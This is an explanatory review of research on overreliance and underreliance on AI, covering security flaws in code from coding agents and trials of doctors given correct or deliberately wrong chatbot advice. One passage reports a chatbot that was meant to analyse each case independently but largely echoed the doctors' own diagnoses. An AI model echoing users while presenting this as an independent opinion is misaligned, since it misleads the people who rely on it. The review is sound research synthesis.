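Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate of 0.12 for human-only commits. Their rate was also about 3.2 times that of collaborative commits, so code that people wrote with an agent was not much worse than code they wrote alone.

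The ratio has changed greatly as the data have grown. In the April release it was about nine, with 0.76 warnings per 1,000 lines for vibe-coded commits and 0.08 for human-only ones. By September, Baumann and colleagues had more than three times as many sessions. Agents may have improved since April, or the first sample may have been unusual. The April data also showed that vibe-coded commits removed more existing problems, at 0.52 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.04.

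Dividing by lines added makes large and small commits comparable, but lines differ greatly in how likely they are to trigger a warning. A single scanner rule produced 33% of the new warnings. It flags automated build scripts that load outside software by a version label, because the label's owner could later attach it to different code. This is a real weakness, but if developers have agents write their build scripts, the agents' code will trigger these warnings even if the scripts are no worse than people would write. A developer who adds thousands of lines of text or data could lower the human-only rate without writing safer code. The rate per line also doesn't measure the total number of flaws, which could rise at the same rate if an agent enables someone to write three times as much code.

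Developers chose whether to use an agent or write the code themselves, so the two kinds of commit may differ in other ways. For example, people may use vibe coding for new projects, unfamiliar languages or prototypes they never intend to release. Developers in the human-only group also had an agent open and could ask it questions, so they were not working without AI. All the developers had chosen to publish their session records, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the recording tool. A fair test would randomly assign similar developers to do the same tasks with or without access to an agent.

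A scanner also detects only the patterns it was written to find. In three of the earlier experiments, researchers tried automated tools and decided to read the code themselves. Asare and colleagues found that CodeQL, a widely used scanner, missed every vulnerability in their test samples. Sandoval and colleagues rejected static scanners because the tools raised too many false alarms and missed too many real bugs, and Mousavi and colleagues found no tool that could detect the flaws in their Gmail task. Semgrep may therefore flag harmless code and miss real vulnerabilities. If agents and people make different kinds of mistakes, these errors could make the gap between them look larger or smaller than it is.

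Even with these problems, the result is a reason to check agents' code carefully, though it does not show that agents make a given developer's work 3.8 times less secure.

### From accepting suggestions to approving finished work

The assistant in Sandoval's experiment offered at most 64 tokens at a time, or roughly 250 characters, and the student decided whether to keep them before moving on. An agent, by contrast, may change many files before the developer looks at any of them. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns in the SWE-chat records lasted about 55 minutes or more. Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

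Developers who use coding agents now review a finished piece of work instead of judging each suggestion. They must work out what the agent did and why, and they may have no solution of their own to compare with it. Agents also run commands before anyone approves the result, so they are only partly advisory systems.

Baumann and colleagues report that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Interruptions were especially common just after the agent had finished a plan and before it changed any code, so some developers evidently check the approach first.

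These figures have two weaknesses as evidence of careful review. The researchers used a language model to label the corrections and rejections, and its labels for whether a message was an objection matched human labels only 79% of the time. More importantly, the labels don't show whether an objection was about security. A developer who reports that a new feature is broken may have checked only whether it runs.

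Developers also kept more of the agent's code when they left the writing to it, committing 65.0% of its lines in vibe coding sessions and 55.9% in collaborative ones. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agents may have produced more suitable code in the vibe coding sessions, or the developers may have looked at it less closely. The records also tend to omit sessions in which developers threw everything away, because the logs of those sessions never reached the project, and this makes developers look more accepting than they are.

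An acceptance rate for bad advice is hard to calculate from such data because one approval may cover several hundred sound lines of code and a single dangerous one.

### What remains of the claim about confidence

In the Stanford experiment, people with an assistant gave their code higher security ratings than the control group did on all five tasks. Mousavi and colleagues similarly asked their developers whether they believed they had solved each task securely. The table shows how many agreed or strongly agreed.

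| Task | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 14 of 22 (64%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Gmail access | 17 of 22 (77%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Both tasks | 31 of 44 (70%) | 31 of 44 (70%) |

None of the programs the researchers assessed was fully secure, so about 70% of these judgements were wrong, both with and without Copilot. The figure is slightly uncertain for the Gmail task, because the researchers did not check the security of programs that needed more than minor repairs, and most of the broken programs came from people without Copilot. Three of 44 developers disagreed that their code was secure when they had Copilot, compared with eight of 44 without it, but the researchers found no significant effect of Copilot on these judgements.

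Jost and colleagues also found high confidence in every group. On a seven-point scale, developers rated the security of their solutions at 5.23 on average without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, although the typical working program avoided only about two of the five flaws. The small rise in confidence with Gemini may have been justified, since scores also rose slightly. Users of the paid version did not trust Gemini more often to generate secure code, averaging 4.06 out of 7 compared with 4.20 for users of the free version.

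The later studies therefore support only part of the Stanford claim. Developers often believe that insecure code is secure, but they do so about as often without an assistant. Some do not know which flaws to look for. One freelancer interviewed by Jost and colleagues said they trusted Gemini's code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

Developers' confidence in their code may be different when they use agents. Someone who has written none of the code might feel less sure of it, or a finished program that runs might reassure them. Baumann and colleagues collected session records but did not ask developers how secure they thought their code was, so their data cannot show whether either effect occurs.

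## Trials that gave doctors access to a chatbot

Doctors with access to a chatbot have usually scored better on written patient cases than doctors without one, although the best-known early trial found almost no difference. Results from working clinics are less encouraging, and a large randomised trial in Kenya found no clear benefit to patients.

These trials also provide much of the evidence of underreliance in medicine, because doctors and other health workers often received correct advice and did not use it. The trials provide less evidence about overreliance, because most of the researchers compared average scores without recording which answers the advice had changed.

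### An early trial of GPT-4 for diagnosis

At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly divided 50 US doctors into two groups of 25 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. One group could also use GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

The doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which are written patient cases. The researchers chose the six from a set of 105 that had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen the answers in training. Each described a real patient and included the history, examination findings and laboratory results. The researchers avoided simple cases and very rare ones, and replaced terms that would give the diagnosis away. For example, they changed "livedo reticularis" to a "purple, red, lacy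 rash".

For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one. They chose the most likely diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the answers out of 19. They gave up to 3 points for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings, 2 for the final diagnosis and 2 for the next steps. A doctor who chose the wrong final diagnosis might lose only 2 points, so the score measures the quality of the reasoning more than whether the doctor was right.

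The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The middle half of scores ran from 66% to 87% with GPT-4 and from 63% to 84% without it. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, Goh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 added two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from four points worse to eight points better. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Doctors with GPT-4 also had 1.9 times the odds of giving a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct, but the interval was 0.9 to 4.0, so that result is inconclusive too.

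The researchers also gave the six cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and the middle half of its scores ran from 82% to 97%. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it (95% confidence interval, 2 to 30).

### Why the doctors gained so little

A doctor who pasted a whole case into GPT-4 and copied a typical reply could have expected to score about 92%. The doctors who had GPT-4 scored 76%, so they missed most of the benefit it could have provided. Some may have asked narrow questions or left out important findings, and so never got GPT-4's best answer. Others may have seen a correct answer and rejected it, which is underreliance.

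The trial cannot show which of these happened more often, because Goh and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4 gave doctors a correct answer or how often the doctors rejected a correct answer. They did save the doctors' conversations with GPT-4, and confirmed that all 22 doctors whose records survived had used it. Inexperience with chatbots is a plausible explanation, because 16 of the 25 doctors given GPT-4 had never used one, had tried one only once, or used one less than once a month. Doctors who used chatbots more often seemed to gain more from GPT-4, but the groups were too small to confirm this.

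GPT-4's own score is also a poor guide to how it would do in a clinic. The researchers developed its instructions over several attempts and gave it every case in full, along with the questions. Other doctors had already interviewed and examined the patients, ordered the tests and decided what to write down. The marking scheme may also have helped GPT-4, because most of the points were for listing relevant findings, and a language model can produce long lists quickly. The comparison is based on only 18 answers to six cases, which is partly why the interval is so wide.

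### Later trials on vignettes

Later trials used different tasks, newer models and more help for doctors. The same group tested GPT-4 on treatment decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the six diagnostic vignettes with a version of GPT-4 they had set up to discuss cases with doctors. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, showed doctors GPT-5's suggested diagnoses for difficult kidney cases.

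All of these researchers also scored the model alone, so it is possible to calculate how much of its advantage the doctors captured:

Share of the gap closed = (score with the model − score without it) ÷ (model's own score − score without it)

| Trial | Doctors | Without the model | With the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
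| Same group, treatment decisions | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, chatbot consulted first | 27 | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Everett and colleagues, chatbot consulted second | 43 | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney cases | 97 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The shares are rough because they depend on small differences between uncertain scores. Everett and colleagues also give the model's average as 90% in one place and 87% in another. But the early trial had by far the smallest gain relative to what the model could do, at 11%.

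In the treatment trial, doctors received each case in stages and answered questions about what to do next. Those with access to GPT-4 scored an estimated 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The scores look low because the marking scheme covered nearly every reasonable answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

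Part of the gain came from longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit fell to 3.7 points but remained statistically significant. Doctors lost no points for wrong answers, so a doctor who copied a good suggestion and a bad one would score the same as one who copied only the good one. The researchers therefore rated possible harm separately. They judged that 12.7% of answers with GPT-4 had a medium or high likelihood of causing harm, compared with 14.3% without it. Severe harm was about equally common, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it.

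Everett and colleagues tried to make the chatbot easier for doctors to use effectively. It listed its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's, and commented on where the two lists agreed and disagreed. Some doctors consulted it before answering, while others answered first, pasted their answers in with the case, and then revised them.

No group in this trial worked without the chatbot throughout. The 75% in the table is the average first score of the doctors who consulted it second. They knew they could revise their answers, so they may not have tried as hard at first. Bentegeac and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen, because doctors who were going to see GPT-5's suggestions got 25.4% of cases right beforehand, compared with 37.2% for the control group. However, 75% is very close to what a control group scored on the same six vignettes in 2023.

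The redesigned chatbot also tended to repeat what doctors had told it. Everett and colleagues instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But its list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the doctor had pasted them in, compared with only 3% of the time when it analysed the same case without seeing them. A doctor might therefore mistake the chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion when it was partly repeating the doctor's own.

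Training doctors is another way to improve how they use a model. LUMS, a university in Pakistan, reports that 58 doctors completed 20 hours of training on AI tools, including how to recognise the tools' mistakes. Those who then had GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with conventional online resources scored 43%. This gain is much larger than in the 2023 trial, but it does not show that training helped, because both groups were trained. To measure the effect of training, researchers would also need a group with GPT-4o and no training.

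Two other trials found benefits. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* found that access to GPT-4o improved the performance of 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands on vignettes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors interview simulated patients by voice. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to some of the 260 consultations and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. The doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so the benefit might be smaller in ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

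### Correct suggestions that doctors did not use

Bentegeac and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of underreliance. Every doctor in the AI group answered each case, saw suggestions that GPT-5 had already produced, and could then revise their answer. The doctors still did worse than GPT-5, and poor prompting cannot explain this because they did not have to write prompts.

In 178 cases, the doctors were wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was correct. They corrected their answer in 85 of these cases, giving a RAIR of 47.8%, and left the correct suggestion out of their answer in the other 93. An answer counted as right if any of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct, so doctors could have added GPT-5's suggestion without giving up their own preferred diagnosis.

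These doctors may have had good reason to doubt GPT-5, which was wrong in almost a quarter of cases when it worked alone. Still, a doctor who always adopted its suggestions would have scored about 77%, compared with the group's 57.5%.

Underreliance also occurs with AI systems other than chatbots. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. An image-reading system outperformed 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its results did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The team concluded that the radiologists had given the system's output too little weight, which the team called "automation neglect".

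### Studies in working clinics

In a clinic, somebody must gather the information that a vignette would supply, and a mistake can affect a patient. The main studies in working clinics come from Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the people who received the advice were health workers with three-year diplomas rather than doctors. These workers often treat patients where doctors are scarce.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes in the background and alerts them to possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), researchers from both organisations compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Penda had to actively encourage its clinicians to use the tool.

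Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. In 2025 they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days to see whether treatment failed.

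Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have prevented some failures, but the trial did not establish this.

Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to rate their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. But the researchers found no improvement in how officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, and officers with the tool identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% compared with 54%). Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, but independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

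Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. The experts considered its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In 716 cases, the experts considered the officer's choice unjustified.

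These totals imply that underreliance was common. Even if the 716 unjustified choices included all 82 cases with neutral or unsafe advice and all 195 cases in which officers followed the advice fully, 439 cases would remain in which an officer did not fully follow good advice and, in the experts' view, had no good reason.

However, experts reading records may overrate the advice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, one of 21 health workers wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the patient, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was revised. These ratings exclude the first 169 patients because of a software error. The health workers' plans were only for the study, so bad advice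 could not harm anyone.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly described the model's comments as helpful. Senior doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no overall improvement. After reading the comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

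The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and they were about as likely to move a plan's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's, although the researchers had trained them to treat the recommendations as possibly wrong.

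The doctors' plans are an imperfect standard, since doctors also make mistakes and had information that the health workers lacked. Even so, the Nigerian results are a reason for caution about the Kenyan findings. Some Kenyan officers who ignored advice may have known something about the patient that was not in the notes.

### Right answers that doctors gave up

Average scores in a trial can hide cases where doctors gave up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong advice. This applies to both early GPT-4 trials and to the trial of trained doctors in Pakistan. The harm ratings in the treatment trial have the same limitation, because they also compare group totals.

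Everett and colleagues found that some doctors who answered first and then consulted the chatbot did worse afterwards. They looked at the four points awarded for the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. That score rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. All but one of the falls were by a single point. The researchers did not report whether the chatbot had given wrong advice in those 12 cases, so some doctors may have abandoned a good answer on their own.

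Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. The share that stayed right, almost 99%, is probably not an RSR, which would count only the right first answers for which GPT-5 was wrong. The 69 seem to be all of the AI group's right first answers, since the group gave roughly half of the trial's 556 answers and 25.4% of its first answers were right, which comes to about 70. A doctor could also add a wrong suggestion to the list of three diagnoses, even at the top, and still count as right.

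Cusacovich and colleagues avoided this second problem by looking at the doctor's first-choice diagnosis. They also ran the assistant in the background of consultations where the doctor could not see it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The assistant worked only from the conversation, so a doctor who forgot to ask an important question could lead both to the same mistake.

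The 17-point difference is a better estimate of overreliance than the 55.8%, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the study had too few wrong suggestions to be conclusive. Researchers can address this by adding errors deliberately, as in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They can also record doctors' answers before and after showing them advice that is often wrong, as Chanda and colleagues did with dermatology questions.

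## Trials that gave doctors wrong chatbot advice

In a 2025 trial, doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower on vignettes when researchers put errors into half of the chatbot advice they could consult. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI tools and judging the output, and they were free to ignore the advice. In a follow-up trial in 2026, doctors scored 7.6 points higher when each recommendation came with a coloured signal based on three language models' ratings of its reliability.

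Researchers at LUMS, the university in Lahore that also ran the access trial of trained doctors, led both trials. Neither trial included a group of doctors working without advice, so the first shows how much worse doctors did when the advice contained errors than when it was correct, but not whether they would have done better without a chatbot.

### The first Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that recruited 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and randomly divided them into two groups of 22. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, in person or by video call. The doctors could consult GPT-4o's recommendations for each case as well as their conventional resources.

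One group could see GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The cases came in random order, so doctors could not work out a pattern.

The trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. An invented example would be advice that ranks pneumonia first for a patient whose swollen leg and sudden breathlessness suggest a blood clot in the lung. The effect in such a trial depends heavily on how hard the errors are to spot, so different errors could have produced a much larger or smaller effect.

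Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. Participants answered the same kinds of question as in Goh's trial, but the top diagnosis counted for far more. The researchers' first plan, in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave two points for the best top diagnosis, the same as Goh's scheme. The later registration gave 18 points for it and nine for a reasonable alternative, while each plausible diagnosis, correct finding or next step earned at most one point. It still listed the trial as recruiting, which suggests that the researchers changed the weights before they had all the results.

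If the graders in the Lahore trial gave one point for the findings supporting each diagnosis and one for the findings against it, the maximum score was 30 points, and the top diagnosis made up 60% of it, compared with about 11% in Goh's trial. Giving the top diagnosis this much weight suits a study of wrong diagnoses, but it means that the 14-point loss in Lahore is not comparable with the two-point gain in Goh's trial.

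| Measure | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

### Why the adjusted difference is larger

The raw difference is one group's average minus the other's. The adjusted difference is an estimate of what that gap would be if the groups had matched on the other factors the researchers accounted for. With only 22 doctors in each group, random assignment can easily put more of the stronger doctors in one group. If some doctors did not finish, one group may also have answered more of the easy cases.

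In a simple linear model, the two figures are related like this:

Adjusted difference = raw difference − difference expected from the make-up of the groups

−14.0 = −11.6 − 2.4

The adjustment therefore implies that the doctors who received the errors would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the others if both groups had received the same advice. The errors instead left them 11.6 points behind. For the top diagnosis, the implied advantage was 3.9 points. Adjusted estimates depend on what researchers choose to adjust for, but the raw differences are also large.

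The confidence interval for the overall score, which extends 5.7 points either side of the estimate, may be too narrow. The standard deviations were 19.7 points with correct advice and 30.5 with errors. A simple calculation from these gives a margin of about 6.2 points, even treating all 264 possible answers as independent, which they were not because each doctor answered up to six cases. Adjusting for the difficulty of the cases could have legitimately narrowed the interval. An interval 50% wider would still exclude zero.

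### The loss on the cases with errors

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss in the cases with wrong advice would be twice the average, or about 28 points on the overall score and 37 points on the top diagnosis.

Scores varied more in the group that received errors, which fits this explanation. Some doctors may have caught an error and scored well, while others accepted it and lost most of the marks. But a doctor who noticed one error might also have started to reject sound advice in the other three cases, so part of the loss may have come from underreliance.

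Some doctors never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. If the errors affected only those who did, the loss of 28 points on flawed cases becomes roughly 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7) among doctors who looked at the advice. Optional use can therefore dilute the measured effect of bad advice, and the loss might be larger in a hospital whose software displays a recommendation automatically.

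### What the missing comparison means

The researchers planned to measure automation bias by the gap in scores between the two groups. But on a flawed case, one group had correct advice and the other had wrong advice, so the gap combines two effects. Doctors with wrong advice lacked the help of correct advice, and some may also have abandoned a right answer they would have reached on their own.

Suppose 70% of doctors would diagnose a case correctly alone, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The Lahore design would find a 30-point gap between the two advice groups. Only 10 of those points would be harm from the wrong advice, and the other 20 would come from not having correct advice. Doctors who rejected the wrong advice and worked the case out themselves would show no automation bias, but would still score lower on average than doctors given correct advice.

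The loss of correct advice could explain much of the Lahore result. In the university's trial of access to GPT-4o, trained doctors scored 28 percentage points higher with the model than with conventional resources alone. Scores may not be comparable across the two trials, but this gain suggests that correct advice can greatly help doctors like these. The researchers' conclusion that the errors lowered scores "by inducing automation bias" is therefore stronger than the Lahore trial's design can support. The trial does show that the errors lowered scores even with a doctor in charge.

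For the same reason, the 73.3% average does not show that the flawed chatbot was worse than no chatbot. If doctors working alone would have scored 65% on these cases, then even advice that was wrong half the time raised their scores, but it lowered them if they would have scored 80%. A third group without advice would have shown which was true.

### Error rate, vignettes and sample size

The researchers set the error rate at three in six, about twice GPT-5's rate on the difficult kidney cases in Bentegeac's trial. If each wrong recommendation lowered a score by 28 points, as estimated above, a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time would lower the average score by 2.8 points compared with one that was always right.

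However, each error could do more harm when errors are rare, because doctors would have less reason to be suspicious. Doctors in the Lahore trial had several chances to notice a mistake, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram study first saw ten correct suggestions. A doctor whose chatbot has been right for a month might check it even less. So although the 50% error rate probably exaggerates the average harm from errors in ordinary use, it may understate how readily doctors accept any one of them.

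The use of vignettes also makes it uncertain how well the results apply to real clinics. A doctor in a clinic can ask the patient another question or repeat a test, and may discover that the chatbot was wrong. But the Lahore doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no other patients waiting, while doctors in many clinics have less time.

The sample of 44 doctors was large enough for the main comparison but too small to reliably compare groups such as recent graduates and specialists. The researchers had planned for 50 doctors, which they expected would let them detect a difference of eight points. With 44, they could still detect a difference of 14 points.

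### Whether training protected the doctors

The 20-hour course taught doctors to write prompts and evaluate the output critically, but they still did much worse when the advice contained errors. Such training is not enough for doctors to reliably catch a chatbot's errors.

Like the university's access trial, this one had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost more.

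Some evidence suggests that brief instruction does not teach people to recognise bad advice. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that it had affected them but apparently not whether it had helped.

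Like the Lahore doctors, all these students had received the training. Hayden and colleagues also had no group that reconsidered the case without the chatbot, so some of the 26 might have abandoned a good answer even without its advice. The trained health workers in Abaluck's Nigerian study similarly struggled to identify the useful recommendations.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

In June 2026 the Lahore team posted the results of a second trial, which tested a way to help doctors decide when to be suspicious of a chatbot's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses "nudge" to mean a cue that steers people's attention but leaves the decision to them.

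The 72 doctors in this trial had also completed AI training. They worked through six vignettes and could open a panel of advice from GPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice given to both groups contained deliberate errors. The researchers generated the advice beforehand so that a doctor's skill at writing prompts would not affect the result. This also meant that doctors could not ask the model to justify a suspicious claim.

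For one group, the panel also displayed the nudge. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes, and rated the particular recommendation with a number and a colour.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces the trial's registration, which explains how the researchers planned to calculate the rating. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, would each state how confident they were in the recommendation:

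Average confidence = (Claude's rating + Gemini's rating + GPT-5.1's rating) ÷ 3

| Average confidence | Colour |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions | Red |
| At least that accuracy, but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions is 80%. If the models give ratings of 90%, 85% and 50%, the average is 75% and the signal is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 50% average about 83%, so the signal is orange despite the one low rating. The signal is green only if all three ratings are 100%, and even then the panel displays a general warning.

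The boundary between red and orange depends on comparing a model's stated confidence in one answer with its accuracy over many questions, which are different quantities. If the models usually state about 90% confidence, few recommendations will turn red, however many are wrong. The signal is useful only if the models state noticeably lower confidence in bad advice.

### When the three models share an error

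The researchers averaged three ratings so that one badly calibrated model would not determine the colour. This works best if the models make different mistakes. If each model misses 20% of wrong recommendations and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same error only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always fail on the same cases, that figure rises to 20%, and the second and third models catch no additional errors.

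If all three models made the same mistake, the doctor could be worse off than with no signal. For example, all three might rate a wrong diagnosis at 95%, and the doctor would see an orange light with a high number beside it. This risk is higher because GPT-5.1 both wrote the original advice and helped to rate it. If it misread a laboratory result when writing the advice, it could easily misread it again when rating it.

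The trial is a weak test of this problem because the researchers planted the errors. GPT-5.1 had not made these mistakes itself, so it may have recognised the right diagnosis when it rated the altered advice. When a model makes its own mistake, something in the case has misled it and may mislead the other models too. The traffic light could therefore work better against planted errors than against those doctors would meet in practice.

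### Whether the nudge led doctors to reject wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues found that the group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to about as large as the loss in the first trial.

The researchers wanted to improve scores on the cases with flawed advice, but their abstract reports only a single difference between the groups, without separate results for cases with flawed and sound advice. Doctors may have rejected more of the wrong recommendations. But a high rating could also have persuaded them to accept correct advice they would otherwise have ignored, which would have reduced underreliance instead. The nudge might also have made doctors work more carefully on every case.

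If the 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases and came entirely from the three flawed ones, the gain on those would be about 15 points. That would be roughly half the estimated loss on flawed cases in the first trial, although the second trial used a newer model and may have used easier or harder errors. The researchers have promised to release data on individual participants when the paper is published, which should make it possible to compare the flawed cases with the others.

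Researchers may not be able to tell which part of the nudge worked, because doctors received the accuracy figure and the traffic light together. A reminder that ChatGPT is often wrong might have done as much as ratings from three models. To find out, researchers could give one group only the reminder and another group both parts.

Neither Lahore trial can supply an RAIR or an RSR, because the researchers assessed each case only once.

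### How the form and timing of advice matter

Two other experiments suggest that doctors' response to wrong advice depends on how and when they receive it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors diagnosed radiology cases with advice from a model in one of several formats. The table shows how often they followed the model when its diagnosis was wrong. When the advice was a list of possible diagnoses, following the model means choosing the first one.

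| Format of the advice | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reply | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of possible diagnoses | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No such cases | 30.4% |

These doctors followed a wrong first entry in a list more than twice as often as they followed a wrong single answer in the standard reply, even though a list could remind them of alternatives. The format may not be the only reason, because the model could have made different mistakes in each format, and those at the top of a list may have been more plausible. The percentages may also include doctors who would have made the same mistake unaided.

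Chatbots' fluent language may also make automation bias more likely. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test it directly. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors who judged skin conditions with help from a diagnostic AI model. Some participants also saw explanations written by a language model.

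These explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied wrong advice. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. This suggests that knowing the subject protects people better than knowing in general that AI can be wrong, although the study did not compare the two directly.

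The doctors deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if it came with a language model's explanation. The Lahore doctors could open the advice at any time, so some may have read the wrong diagnosis before thinking of one themselves.

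## A study of doctors judging a chatbot's citations

Unlike the Lahore researchers, Chanda and colleagues recorded doctors' answers before and after showing them a chatbot's answer with its sources. In their August 2026 preprint, 46 doctors made 736 decisions on dermatology questions, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

But in 48 of those decisions, the doctor was right at first and the chatbot was wrong. The doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of these 48. In 15 of the 17, the doctor had judged that the chatbot's citations supported its wrong answer.

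### How the chatbot found its sources

The chatbot, CORA, uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to answer. For these questions, it searched a dermatology textbook and 72 European guidelines on skin conditions.

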